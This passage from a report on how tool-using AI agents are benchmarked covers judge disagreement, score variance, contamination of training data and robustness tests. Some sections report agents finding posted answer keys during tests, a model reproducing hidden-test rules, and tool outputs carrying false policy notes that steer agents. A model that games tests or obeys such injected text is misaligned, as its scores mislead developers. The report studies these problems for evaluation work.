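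For MCP-Atlas, Bandi and colleagues first used Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge and compared it with three human annotators on 100 tasks. It agreed with the majority of the annotators 78% of the time. They later had three newer models judge every run of the 20 tested models. Each tested model's pass rate varied by 2.1 to 4.6 points depending on the judge, and Claude Opus 4.7 came second, third or fifth. Bandi's team therefore treats small differences near the top of the ranking as uncertainty about the grading. The judges could also agree and still be wrong, because none of them received the tool calls and all could accept the same invented fact.

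In the 2026 outside audit by Vaghasiya and colleagues, experts disagreed with 29 of 95 verdicts on LiveMCPBench (30.5%) and 12 of 89 on MCP-Atlas (13.5%). One plausible reason for the gap is that checking a short claim against an answer is easier than judging a long run as a whole.

The higher figure describes OpenBench's version of LiveMCPBench, which differs from the one that Mo's team validated. It generates new criteria each time, and its judge is GPT-4.1 mini instead of DeepSeek-V3. In the team's own tests, GPT-4.1 mini agreed with people about 75% of the time, compared with 69.5% in the audit. The audit used only one agent, based on MiniMax-M2.7. It doesn't report how many of the wrong verdicts were passes, so it is unclear whether correcting them would raise or lower the agent's score.

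### Twenty-three runs of the same set-up

Vaghasiya's team also repeated the whole LiveMCPBench evaluation 23 times without changing the set-up. The scores ranged from 57.9% (55 tasks) to 76.8% (73 tasks), with a mean of 69.4% and a standard deviation of 5.4 points. The standard deviation is more useful than the 18.9-point range for judging a single score, because a range tends to widen as the number of runs grows. A standard deviation of 5.4 points implies that two runs of the same agent would differ by more than 7.6 points about a third of the time.

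To see how large this variation is, suppose that every task were a coin toss with a 69.4% chance of success. The standard deviation of the score would then be

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.694 \times 0.306}{95}} \approx 0.047,$$

or 4.7 points. Real tasks should produce less variation than this if their outcomes are independent, because some are easy enough to pass every time and others are too hard to pass at all. The observed 5.4 points are slightly above this ceiling. With only 23 runs, the excess could be chance. It could also mean that some problems affected many tasks in the same run, as when a search service fails for an hour.

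The judge is only one source of the variation. In each repetition, the agent attempted the tasks again, the live services may have responded differently, and the judge generated new criteria before giving its verdicts. Vaghasiya and colleagues acknowledge that their figures combine variation in the agent with variation in the grading, and that separating the two would require scoring the same saved runs repeatedly.

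Such an experiment could start with ten complete runs of the benchmark, saved with all their tool calls and responses. The judge would score each saved run ten times using the same criteria. Any differences between the scores of one run would come from the judge's verdicts, since the agent's behaviour is fixed. The researchers would then repeat the scoring with newly generated criteria each time, and any additional variation would come from the criteria. Finally, they would average each run's scores and compare the averages. Any remaining differences, after allowing for the noise left in the averages, would come from the agent and the live tools.

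The results might be surprising because variances add up, not standard deviations. If grading alone had a standard deviation of 3 points, a perfectly consistent grader would reduce the total standard deviation only from 5.4 to about 4.5 points. Developers who wanted a stable score would then gain more from averaging several runs than from improving the judge.

### Fixed simulations and live tools

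A fixed simulation gives every model the same records, tools and responses, so a test can be repeated years later. Its designers also know the correct final state, so a program can check whether the agent reached it. But the agent faces only the difficulties the designers thought to include.

Live tools return real data, real error messages and badly organised web pages, but they also change. Mo and colleagues cite a finding that 55.6% of the APIs in ToolBench, a 2023 benchmark, are no longer available. Bandi and colleagues warn that changes to online services could make some of their tasks impossible and others trivial.

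Live tools also make it harder to compare models fairly. Two models tested in different months may get different search results, and a model tested when a service is busy may run into more errors. In *BrowseComp-Plus*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2026) criticise search benchmarks for relying on commercial search services whose workings researchers can't inspect. Searching a fixed collection of documents gives every model the same material, but the agent doesn't have to deal with dead links or blocked sites.

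Most MCP benchmarks compromise between the two approaches. LiveMCPBench excludes servers that require an access key, which makes the benchmark easier to repeat but leaves out many of the services a company's agent would use. MCP-Atlas includes services such as Slack and Notion and fills them with fixed data. The campaign records in the Castleman task therefore stay the same, but a model can't get them from general training data. This partly resolves the conflict between keeping answers stable and preventing memorisation, at least for tasks that remain private.

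Scores on the same data aren't comparable over time if the evaluation changes. In April 2026, Scale AI replaced the MCP-Atlas judge, added retries after temporary tool errors, and replaced a limit of 20 turns with a limit of 100 tool calls. Claude Opus 4.5's score rose from 62.3% to 69.8%. Because Scale AI made all the changes at once, nobody can tell how much of the increase came from the new judge.

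As of October 2026, the two highest scores on the leaderboard were 88.1% for Muse Spark 1.1 and 87.2% for Fable 5.1, each with a margin of error of about two points. Bandi and colleagues calculate these margins by resampling the tasks from one set of results, so the margins reflect how much scores could vary with the choice of tasks, but not with a different judge or a second run.

Recording the responses of live tools and replaying them later would preserve real data while keeping conditions the same. But the recording only contains responses to calls that have already been made. If a new agent searches for "Cowboys 2024 record" and the recording contains only "Dallas Cowboys wins 2024", the replay has nothing to return, and the agent may fail because it worded its search differently.

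## Test items and test formats in training data

A benchmark with fixed tasks is easy to repeat, but its questions and answers have more time to spread online and into training data. This exposure takes several forms, which affect the meaning of a score in different ways.

| Form of exposure | Example | What a high score may reflect |
|---|---|---|
| Test items in pretraining data | A web page listing test questions with their answers | Recall of those items |
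| Declared training on part of a benchmark | A team trains on half the tasks and tests on the rest | Skill with that benchmark's tools and style of task |
| Training on synthetic tasks in the benchmark's format | New conversations that use similar simulated services | Skill that may not extend to other tools |
| Finding posted answers during the test | An agent's search returns a copy of the answer key | Success at finding the key |

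A score is inflated if it overstates how well the model would do on comparable tasks it has not seen. The presence of test items in its training data doesn't prove this on its own, because the model may have learned nothing from an item that appeared once, or may have been able to solve the item anyway.

### Test items in pretraining data

Most developers don't publish their training data, so outsiders look for traces of test items in what a model writes. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) examined four base models, which have been pretrained but not yet trained to act as assistants. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples from a benchmark and one new question, then let it keep writing after its answer. They counted a test item as leaked only if the model wrote out the item's complete question and reference answer, neither of which was in the input.

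Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, including a typo, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9%. When the researchers marked every leaked item as wrong, ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which moved it from first to last of the four models. DeepSeek's average fell by only 1.5 points. The adjustment is deliberately harsh and cuts ERNIE's HumanEval score from 100% to 3.7%, although the model could surely have solved some of those problems without seeing them first.

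None of the 20 benchmarks tests function calling, but the method would work on BFCL. Researchers could show a base model a few BFCL items with their schemas and reference calls, and check whether it writes out the next ones. If it doesn't, it may still have been trained on them, since a model can learn from an item without being able to recite it. The test also requires a base model, which many companies don't release.

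Errors in BFCL's reference answers can also help detect leaks. If a model answers the ARC-AGI question with the mistaken o3-mini date without searching, it may have seen the answer key in training. One match could occur because the model and the key's writer made the same misreading, but many such matches would be hard to explain without a leak.

For the leading commercial models, the evidence mostly shows that test items could have been in the training data, not that they were. Agarwal and colleagues point out that BFCL and four of the other five data sets in their study came out before 31 August 2025, the training cutoff of GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4. They warn that memorisation may have raised those models' scores, but they don't estimate by how much.

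### Declared training on part of a benchmark

Some researchers openly train on BFCL. In *Agentic Reasoning and Tool Integration for LLMs via Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Magazine and colleagues (2025) used 100 of BFCL's 200 base multi-turn tasks to train a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and kept the other 100 for validation. They then tested the model on BFCL's other multi-turn variants and on tau-bench.

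This is legitimate research. The paper states which part of the benchmark it used, and it tests whether a training method works rather than ranking models. The trained model was more than twice as accurate on tau-bench as the original. The training used no tau-bench tasks, so this is good evidence that some of the skill carried over.

The BFCL results need more care because the base and long-context sets seem to contain the same conversations. When Agarwal's team split the multi-turn tasks into single turns, each set produced 745. If they do contain the same conversations, a model trained on 100 base tasks has also been trained on about half of the long-context conversations, and a fair test would leave those out.

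An agent can also be exposed to a benchmark through its memory, without any change to the model. ReMe is a toolkit that lets agents reuse experience from earlier tasks. Its *BFCL Experiment Quick Start Guide* notes that BFCL isn't split into training and validation tasks, and provides a script to split it. The agent attempts the training tasks, and the toolkit turns records of those runs into a memory store. The agent then attempts the validation tasks with and without the store.

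By contrast, *Trajectory2Gym* (2026), which describes a method for generating training conversations, refers to a released division of BFCL into training and evaluation items. Readers therefore can't tell whether two papers' scores on "held-out" BFCL tasks cover the same tasks unless both papers list them. *Trajectory2Gym* follows the official training and test split for tau2-bench, but in tau-bench's airline domain it uses the same 50 tasks to train and test, with new dialogues at test time. The paper states this plainly and doesn't present the result as performance on unseen tasks, but someone copying the score into a comparison table could easily leave out that qualification.

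A model trained on half of a benchmark can't memorise the answers to the other half, but it can still learn what the benchmark's tasks have in common. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues measured this effect in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026). They trained Olmo 3, an open model with public training data, on half of MuSR, a set of reasoning puzzles told as stories. Accuracy on the unseen half rose from 66% to about 87%, as high as on the half used for training. On a separate set of detective puzzles, accuracy stayed at about 28%.

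They call this pattern shallow generalisation, meaning that a gain extends to new items from the same benchmark but not to related benchmarks. The detective puzzles are a weak check, however, because Olmo 3 was close to guessing on them from the start. The results for MBPP, a set of short Python problems, were different:

| Training | MBPP, half used in training | MBPP, unseen half | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
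| None | 46.4% (unseen half) | 46.4% | 55.3% |
| Exact copies | 63.0% | 48.8% | 49.2% |
| Rewritten versions | 55.1% | 53.6% | 67.0% |

Training on exact copies mostly helped with the copied problems, while training on rewritten versions also improved results on a different programming benchmark. Testing on a held-out half of a benchmark therefore can't show whether a model has learned a general skill or patterns specific to that benchmark. Testing on a second benchmark with different tools, such as tau-bench in Singh's study, gives better evidence.

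### Synthetic tasks in a benchmark's format

Developers can also create new training tasks that resemble a benchmark without copying its items. FunReason-MT, one of the data sets in Agarwal's study, contains 13,530 conversations set in BFCL-style environments, including a file system and a messaging service. These conversations train a model on the kind of work that BFCL tests, with a median of 32 tools available for each request.

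Such practice may be useful, since a model that learns to check which folder it is in before moving a file will probably make fewer mistakes with other file systems. But if it learns only the conventions of BFCL's simulated services, a company with different software can infer little from the higher score.

*Magnet* (2025) tried to separate these effects. Its training conversations used BFCL's multi-turn functions along with functions from a broader collection, StableToolBench. The trained model averaged 37.5 on BFCL's multi-turn tasks with the broader collection and 20.5 without it, so familiarity with BFCL's functions can't account for the whole result. The analysis doesn't include training without the BFCL functions, which would show how much that familiarity contributed.

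*Magnet* also compared the sequences of functions in its training data with those in the test. It found exact matches for 0.3% of sequences in the base tasks and none in the other variants, while 5.3% of two-function sequences overlapped. These figures make direct copying unlikely, but they are weaker evidence about whether the training data contains test problems posed in a different way. Spiesberger and colleagues searched Olmo 3's training data for rewritten versions of programming problems and then applied standard filters for removing test items. No single filter caught more than 6.5% of the rewritten versions.

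Overlap can also arise by accident. Agarwal's team held out the whole Glaive data set to test its router on unfamiliar requests. But the team trained the router on the Hermes data set, which includes material derived from Glaive. As a result, 24.5% of the Glaive records (20,572 of 83,814) repeat the text of a Hermes training record, though usually with different tools.

The team reported the problem and split its results accordingly. The comparison below covers requests that only some of the eight candidate models answered correctly, because the router's choice matters only for those requests.

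| Glaive records | Router | Best single model |
|---|---|---|
| Text repeated in the Hermes training data | 86.2% | 78.8% (GPT-5.4) |
| No repeated text | 77.1% | 76.5% (GPT-5.3-chat) |

The router's lead shrinks from more than seven points to less than one, although the router remains much cheaper to run. The two groups of records may differ in other ways, but the comparison suggests most of the router's accuracy advantage on Glaive came from the overlap. Researchers can make this check only with access to the training data.

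Training on tool use can legitimately raise a model's BFCL score. *EnterpriseBench Corecraft* (2026) reports that a model trained in a separate simulated workplace gained 4.5% on BFCL's parallel calls and 7.4% on tau2-bench's retail tasks. On Toolathlon, which has 108 long tasks across 32 software applications, its success rate rose from 18.8% to 25.6%. The simulated workplace involved customer support, which is fairly close to the retail tasks, but Toolathlon covers a much wider range of software.

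### Answers found during the test

An agent with a search tool can look up a test answer that is online, even if the question wasn't in its training data. *Search-Time Data Contamination* (2025) named this problem and noted that the correct labels for several well-known tests were available on public sites such as Hugging Face, which hosts data sets. Public copies of BFCL's search questions include the accepted answers, the intermediate steps and links to supporting pages. An agent could find all of these at once by searching for the wording of a question.

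Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, studied how often this happens with medical questions. They distinguished searches that only returned links to sites likely to host the test from searches that retrieved the question's text or source, or the question with its answer. On MedMCQA, an older benchmark, an agent retrieved the answers to nearly a quarter of the questions.

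Retrieving leaked answers added only an estimated three points to the agent's total score, because it could answer most of the questions anyway. It got 97.5% right in a group where it had retrieved the answer, and 84.4% in a group where its searches had returned only suspicious links. The estimate applies this 13-point difference to a quarter of the questions. It assumes that the two groups were equally difficult, but widely copied questions may well be easier. On a test where the agent would otherwise fail half the questions, the same rate of leakage could add as much as 12 points.

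BFCL grades only the final answer, so checking whether an agent found the facts or the answer key requires a saved record of every search and page visit. Blocking sites known to host the questions would prevent some leaks, but copies may exist on other sites.

### Direct tests of inflation

Researchers can write new items that match the old ones to test whether a benchmark's scores are inflated. If the new items are equally hard, a model with a general skill should do about as well on both sets. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) applied this test to a popular arithmetic benchmark and found signs that some models had overfitted to the original.

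Researchers can also alter existing items. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* compared 89 coding tasks with versions that had different requirements or starting code. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5%, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro from 83.8% to 68.0%. Familiarity with the originals could explain these drops, but the changes may also have made the tasks harder. (Rewording a request without changing the task is mainly a test of robustness.)

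Kimi-K3.1-Pro's output on command-line tasks provides more specific evidence. On 9 of 63 tasks, it included rules that appear only in the hidden tests, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor. When the researchers separately prompted the model to list its instructions for harmonising a melody in the style of Bach, its answer included the four vocal ranges used by the hidden test, which are not in the instructions. A musician might guess similar ranges, and an automatic judge produced the counts, so the comparison with the earlier model is stronger evidence than any single example.

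For tool use, the available comparisons are less clear. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) generated new tasks for tau2-bench, and models that had nearly reached the maximum score on the original tasks did worse on the new ones. But the method is designed to produce difficult tasks, so some of the drop is intended. Comparing benchmarks by release date is also inconclusive. FunReason-MT came out after the training cutoff of GPT-5.4, which scored 59.9% on a sample of it and 96.0% on a sample of BFCL's hand-written single-turn items. Most of that gap could be due to the difference between long conversations and single requests.

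A better test of inflation on BFCL would run a recent model and an older one on both the original items and new ones written in the same way. The older model would be one whose training data can't include the originals. Suppose it scores 70% on the original items and 65% on the new ones, which suggests the new items are about five points harder. If the recent model scores 90% and 75%, difficulty explains about five points of its 15-point gap, and the remaining ten are an estimate of inflation. The estimate would be rough, because a change in difficulty may not affect weak and strong models equally, and a model from before BFCL's release in February 2024 may be too weak at function calling for a useful comparison. None of the studies described here measures inflation on BFCL this way.

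### FuncBenchGen and tasks generated at test time

Another approach is to create new items for each test. *Towards Reliable Benchmarking* (Maekawa, Hassell and colleagues, 2025) introduced FuncBenchGen, a program that generates the tools and the task when the test begins, so a model cannot have memorised the items or look up posted answers.

In a simple version of such a task, the agent is given the value of the variable `mfmjsy`, 731, and has to find the value of `bujxye`. One tool, `func_yep`, takes `mfmjsy` and returns a number with a made-up type and subtype, such as `type_beo` and `subtype_dej`. Another tool requires an input with the same labels and returns `bujxye`. The agent has to match the labels, call `func_yep` and pass its result to the other tool.

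Behind each task is a graph, which the agent never sees. Each function is a point, and an arrow connects two functions if one needs the other's output. The arrows never form a loop. FuncBenchGen builds the task in four steps:

1. It creates a chain of functions that ends at the target. The length of this chain sets the depth of the task.
2. It adds more required functions until the task reaches the chosen size, without exceeding the chosen depth.
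3. It adds functions that the agent doesn't need. Connected distractors can take the output of a required function, so they look like a possible next step. Disconnected distractors cannot.
4. It gives the functions random names and assigns each variable a random three-digit value.

A function returns the correct value only if all its inputs are correct; otherwise it returns a random number with no error message. The agent may make at most twice the minimum number of calls, and it passes if its final answer is right.

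Maekawa and colleagues tested seven models on tasks that required 5, 10 or 20 functions. The tasks had up to 40 distractors according to the main text, though one table caption gives 20. The reported percentages are consistent with 200 runs per model on the 5-function tasks, 450 on the 10-function tasks and 500 on the 20-function tasks.

| Model | 5 functions | 10 functions | 20 functions |
|---|---|---|---|
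| GPT-5 | 72.5% | 38.2% | 15.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.5% | 14.4% | 6.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31.5% | 13.8% | 7.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 7.6% | 4.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 12.0% | 2.2% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0% | 8.2% | 3.8% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 11.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

All these models date from 2025, and current ones are much stronger, so the pattern is more informative than the percentages. Depth made a large difference even when the number of functions stayed the same. With ten required functions, GPT-5 succeeded almost 90% of the time at a depth of one, where the other functions all feed directly into the target, but less than 30% of the time at depths of four to eight. Connected distractors hurt most models' performance more than disconnected ones did. GPT-5 did better with disconnected distractors than with none, though the tests without distractors had only 20 to 50 runs at each size.

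### Lost intermediate values

Calls to functions that didn't exist and calls with the wrong number of inputs together made up at most 2.6% of any model's faulty calls. Between 67% and 81% of faulty calls occurred because the model had not yet obtained a value it needed. In nearly all the rest, the value was available but the model used a wrong one. For example, GPT-5 once obtained a required value on its fifth call, but then passed the output of a distractor function instead.

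A test of single calls would miss most of these failures because the request already supplies the values. The models could usually write a valid call but had difficulty tracking which values they had and where each one belonged.

Maekawa's team tried a simple remedy in which the software returned, after every call, the new value and a list of all the values the model had already obtained, including incorrect ones. The list gave the model no new information. On tasks with five required functions and either no distractors or only connected ones, GPT-5's success rate rose from 62.5% to 81.3%, or 15 more successes in 80 runs. Most of the other models also improved, but Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3 gained little or did slightly worse.

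The gain suggests that GPT-5 failed some tasks because it lost track of earlier results, not because it couldn't work out the order of the calls. A developer could add the same reminder to a real agent by changing the software that returns tool results. However, real tools may return long documents instead of three-digit numbers, so a full list of those results could become too long to help.

### What generated tasks give up

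Maekawa and colleagues argue that FuncBenchGen's graphs resemble real work because in both, each step depends on earlier results. For example, to book a sightseeing tour near a hotel and a taxi for afterwards, an agent has to find the hotel's location, use it to search for tours, choose an available one and then arrange the taxi for the right time.

But the agent in that example can infer what a tool does from a name such as `search_tours`, which it couldn't do with a FuncBenchGen name such as `func_yep`. FuncBenchGen may therefore underestimate a model that is good at understanding ordinary tool descriptions. Its silent failures also make mistakes harder to detect than they often are in practice. For example, a share-trading service would probably reject an unknown ticker, and the agent could correct it.

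In other respects, the generated tasks are easier than real ones. The request is never ambiguous, the necessary information is always available, and there is exactly one correct number. The agent doesn't have to question a customer, follow a policy or avoid a harmful action. The tasks also have no conditional steps or loops, which Maekawa's team leaves for future work. A model that scores low on FuncBenchGen might therefore still be able to book the tour, and one that scores high might not be able to handle a change of plan.

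Generating new tasks doesn't prevent training on the format either. The code for FuncBenchGen is public, so a developer could produce unlimited practice tasks with the same kinds of names, types and graphs. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* raises the related objection that programs that only change the numbers in a problem cover a tiny part of the range of possible problems. FuncBenchGen varies much more than the numbers, but every task still requires the agent to trace typed values through a set of functions. A model could become very good at that without becoming better at using a company's software.

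## Changes of wording, tool list and output format

Researchers can reuse existing tasks and change a detail that should not affect the answer. An agent that understands an order for 100 Acme shares should place the same order when the customer phrases it differently. If its score falls, either the agent or the grader depended on the original phrasing.

### Reworded requests

*On the Robustness of Agentic Function Calling* (Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor, 2025) tested nine models on 200 single-turn BFCL items, with both the original requests and reworded versions. Llama 3.1 70B did the rewording and had to keep every value the same. One request gave a property's price, annual depreciation rate and a number of years, and asked for its depreciated value. The reworded version asked what an asset at that price would be worth if it lost the same percentage each year. One of the researchers checked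 50 rewordings and found no change of meaning.

In a separate test, the researchers kept the original requests but gave the models more tools to choose from.

| Model | Original items | Reworded requests | Added tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 97.5% | 85.0% | 96.5% |
| DeepSeek-V2.5 | 96.5% | 83.5% | 95.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 96.5% | 82.5% | 92.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94.5% | 78.5% | 90.5% |
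| Granite 3.1 8B | 94.5% | 77.0% | 87.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 92.5% | 76.5% | 87.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 91.5% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| o1-mini | 90.5% | 77.0% | 88.5% |

The table leaves out Claude 3.5 Haiku because its published scores are identical to GPT-4o mini's and don't match the percentage changes printed beside them.

Rewording the requests lowered the models' scores by 7 to 17.5 points, but much of that drop probably comes from the grader rejecting valid answers. One item asks for the humidity in "Miami,Florida", and BFCL accepts three values for the location: "Miami", "Miami, Florida" and "FL". The reworded request has "Miami,FL", so the models wrote "Miami, FL", which is not on the list, and failed. A weather service would presumably accept that value and might be more likely to reject "FL", which BFCL accepts although it names only the state.

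A model can pass the original item by copying the place name from the request. If the request is reworded but the list of accepted values isn't extended, the copied name no longer matches and a correct answer is marked wrong. The benchmark already had this fault, since a model that habitually abbreviates state names could fail the original item too.

Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor report that 70–90% of the errors on reworded requests were mismatched values. If all of these values were acceptable, Llama 3.1 70B's drop of 14 points would shrink to between 1 and 4 points. The grader could account for at most that reduction, because a mismatch can also be a real mistake, such as the wrong depreciation rate, and the paper doesn't count acceptable values and real mistakes separately. Regrading the same answers with a fuller list of accepted values for each rewording could show how much of the drop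 the grader caused.

A later experiment, *AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), found smaller effects. It tested 21 models on 199 single-turn items from BFCL and four other benchmarks. It added typos to the requests and reworded the requests, the tool descriptions and the parameter descriptions. Averaged over these four changes, the drop was below five points for every model. The margins of error were around seven points, so no model showed a clear drop.

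The grader in that experiment accepts differences in output format, and the researchers kept only items with a valid, unique reference call. Both choices may have prevented some false negatives, but the items and models also differ from those in the 2025 study. The models were OpenAI's o4-mini and open models with at most 32 billion parameters. Neither experiment shows how much rewording affects the leading models of 2026.

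### Longer tool lists

A working agent often has several tools with overlapping purposes. To imitate this, Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor added about three related tools to each item, raising the average from 2.7 tools to 5.6. One language model wrote requests that were similar to the original but had different answers, and another wrote a tool for each new request. A filter then removed any tool that was nearly identical to an existing one. For a question about the most points a player has scored in a single NBA game, the longer list also included a tool for career points.

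Adding tools lowered the models' scores by between 1 and 7.5 points. The requests and accepted values stayed the same, so the problem with "Miami, FL" can't explain this drop, and the paper treats the failures as real errors. At least one is debatable. When asked for Manchester United's ranking in the Premier League, an agent called a tool that returns the whole league table instead of one that returns a single team's position. The table contains the answer, so the agent could still have replied correctly.

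More recent models perform well with long lists of unrelated tools. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (Patel, Sen and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models from Anthropic and OpenAI, released between November 2024 and July 2026, on 31 BFCL items. Each model first received only the relevant tools, and then 128 tools, most of them from other domains. With standard function calls, the average score fell by 2.3 points. No model lost more than three items, and four models improved. But this result is weak evidence about tools with similar purposes, which are harder to rule out.

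*ToolMATH* (2026) found that adding five distracting tools lowered the accuracy of Claude 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 by at most 0.6 points. This is weak evidence that the models cope well with distracting tools, because they could solve nearly all the tasks without using any. All three still got at least 97.8% right when the researchers removed the tools that the tasks were meant to require, and GPT-5 called a tool in only about 5% of cases. GPT-4o mini, which called tools in 86% of cases, fell from 57.9% to 55.3% when the distractors were added.

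At the other extreme, adding tools lowered most models' scores in the AgentRobustBench tests by 10 to 20 points. In five of the six versions of this change, the new tool had the same name as the correct one, and sometimes the wrong parameters. Names can clash like this in practice when an agent connects to two MCP servers, and Zhou and colleagues cite a report of such a clash freezing OpenAI's agent software. But a duplicate name is a set-up fault that a developer can fix by renaming a tool. *ToolRobustBench* (2026) includes a subtler change that makes the names or descriptions of related tools more alike. For example, it could make a tool that calculates a route harder to tell apart from one that estimates the travel time.

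### Equivalent schemas

Developers can also present the same functions in different ways. A share-trading service might have separate tools for placing and cancelling orders, or a single `order` tool with an argument that selects the action. In *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents*, Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026) rewrote schemas in up to 31 ways and checked that every version could carry out the same actions. They ran 2,748 tasks with 11 models. Software translated each call back into the original action before grading, so the same grader could score every version.

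Cosmetic changes, such as reordering arguments or removing descriptions, left nearly every model close to its original score. Merging all the tools in a domain into one lowered success by a median of 19 points across nine open models. The two commercial models in the study, OpenAI's gpt-6-luna and GLM-5.3-Flash, each varied by 32 points depending on the schema. Both did worst on versions that presented a large catalogue of tools.

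The researchers found a similar pattern when they rewrote the tools of existing benchmarks. On BFCL, four of the new schemas reduced Qwen3-4B's success rate from 33% to 3% or less. The larger and newer Qwen3.5-27B stayed within ten points of its original score after cosmetic changes, but three other schemas lowered its score by 26 to 67 points on BFCL and two MCP or automation benchmarks.

Some agents chose the right action but wrote the call in the old form, such as calling `place_order` after the developers had merged it into `order`. To count these cases, Liu and colleagues ran the tasks again and carried out such calls instead of rejecting them. Many of the tasks that older models had failed then succeeded, but almost none of those failed by the Qwen3.5 models did. The original failures were not grading errors, because real software would reject a call to a tool that no longer exists.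 A developer could, however, write a program to translate old calls into the new form.

An agent can achieve the same things with each schema, but some require more work. One version requires the agent to open a transaction, enter each argument in a separate call and then commit the result, so a drop in performance there partly reflects a longer task. A drop with merged tools is better evidence of poor generalisation because each action still takes one call.

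Training on varied schemas helped, but mainly with the schemas in the training data. Reinforcement learning on the original schema raised Qwen3-4B's success with merged tools by 11 points, while training on seven schemas, including the merged one, raised it by 43 points. On four existing benchmarks with rewritten tools, the model trained on seven schemas gained an average of 3 points on schema types included in its training and 0.3 points on the others.

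### The format of the prompt and the call

BFCL version 4 has its own format-sensitivity test for prompt mode. The test varies the notation of the tool descriptions, the notation the model must use for its call, whether the call needs special tags around it, and whether the instructions are in plain text or Markdown. The leaderboard reports the largest difference between the model's scores across the formats and their standard deviation.

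The spread between formats is informative only alongside the average score, since a model that scores 20% in every format would have no spread. It is also of little use for judging native function-calling mode, where the model's provider decides the format.

According to *BFCL Practical Guide* (2026), an AI-generated page that warns of possible errors, the format sensitivity result doesn't count towards the overall BFCL score. If so, a model could lead the ranking and still fail when a developer asks for calls in XML. People who run BFCL through other software may not see the result at all. EvalScope's description of the benchmark mentions format handling, but none of the 22 test sets EvalScope lists is for format sensitivity.

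Changing the format is also harder in multi-turn tasks. *Notation Matters* changed the notation of both the schemas and the calls for single-turn items, but it could change only the input for multi-turn tasks because BFCL's evaluator requires calls written as Python.

*Beyond Prompts* (2026) describes PRISM, a method that reduces format errors by improving the model's instructions and using software to repair its calls before they reach a tool. If the model writes `expression` where the schema has `math_expression`, the software corrects the name, and it can also convert values to the correct type. Better instructions alone raised the BFCL score by 5.8 points, and the combination raised it by 14.2. A company that uses similar repair software may therefore see fewer failed calls than its model's leaderboard score suggests.

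The same sensitivity can make an improvement look more general than it is. *Attributing Structured-Output Gains in Function Calling* (Chen, Chen and Kong, 2026) examined prompts that appeared to teach models a skill. The researchers converted the outputs to a common form, rescored them, and compared the prompts with controls that dealt only with format. Several of the apparent gains on BFCL came from outputs that fit the required interface better.

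### Calls written as code

A more drastic change of format is to have the model write a short program that calls the tools. Patel and colleagues compared this with standard calls in JSON, a common format for structured data, on 309 single-turn entries from BFCL version 4. If a user asks for the circumference of a circle and the area of a square, the model can either issue two JSON calls or write a Python script that calls both functions. The researchers graded the function names and arguments in both formats against the same reference answers.

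Eleven of the 14 models scored at least as well with code, but the average fell from 78.6% to 77.0% because three OpenAI models lost between 20 and 27 points each. In scripts of more than one line, these models wrote a backslash and the letter n instead of starting a new line, which caused a Python syntax error and a score of zero for the item. The average for the other 11 models rose from 78.0% to 82.3%.

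| Model | JSON calls | Calls in code |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.9% | 55.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 79.3% | 55.0% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 72.2% | 82.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.8% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 84.5% | 86.1% |

GPT-4o, a 2024 model, beats the much newer GPT-5.6-Sol by almost ten points with JSON and loses by 28 points with code. Neither gap credibly measures how well the two models use tools in general. GPT-4o's loss with code comes largely from a punctuation habit, which a developer might be able to correct before running the script. The paper doesn't explain why GPT-5.6-Sol does so poorly with JSON.

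The functions in this comparison only returned their own arguments, so the test could not show whether a model uses results correctly. This matters for 52 additional tasks in which one call depends on another. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 96.2% on these tasks with code and 80.8% with JSON. In one task, the model has to find a circle's circumference and use it as the side length of a square, but the script calculated the circumference itself instead of taking it from the first tool. A model can't do this when it needs information that it can't calculate, such as today's Acme share price.

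Code has a clearer advantage with some models when a task needs many independent calls. Claude Sonnet 5 made every required call in JSON when a task needed up to 70. When a task needed 100, it made them all in code but never in JSON. GPT-5.6-Sol made all 100 in JSON, so the limit isn't inherent to the format.

### Misleading names and assertions

Rewording a request or adding an unrelated tool leaves the correct answer as clear as before. If an agent does worse after such a change, and grading errors don't explain the drop, its original score overstated how general its skill was. Adding misleading information tests something different, because the original BFCL items contain no false statements of this kind. An agent may have the skill that BFCL measures and still be misled. A lower score then reveals a weakness that BFCL didn't test, but it doesn't make the original score wrong.

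Misleading tool names caused some of the largest drops in accuracy in the AgentRobustBench tests. Zhou and colleagues added a similar tool with a suffix such as `_Fast` or `_Budget`, while the descriptions showed that the original tool was the better choice. Accuracy fell by around 40 points on average across six versions of this test. Agents often chose tools by name rather than description. Larger models were not reliably better. The 32-billion-parameter version of LoopTool scored 77.9% on the unchanged items and the 8-billion version scored 71.4%, but both scored below 30% with the misleading tools.

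False statements can also come from a user or from a tool's output. Waqas, Golthi and colleagues (2025), in *Assertion-Conditioned Compliance*, added them to 197 of BFCL's 200 base multi-turn tasks. In some conditions, the user confidently or hesitantly suggests an operation that sounds plausible but is wrong for the task. For example, a customer asking for the price of Acme might add that placing a small order will show it. In another condition, a tool's output includes a supposed policy note that contradicts what the user wants.

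The researchers tested 11 open models. They recorded how often each model succeeded at the task under BFCL's normal grading, and how often it carried out the suggested operation in the same turn.

| Model | Success without a false statement | Largest change in success (points) | Followed a confident user | Followed a tool's note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
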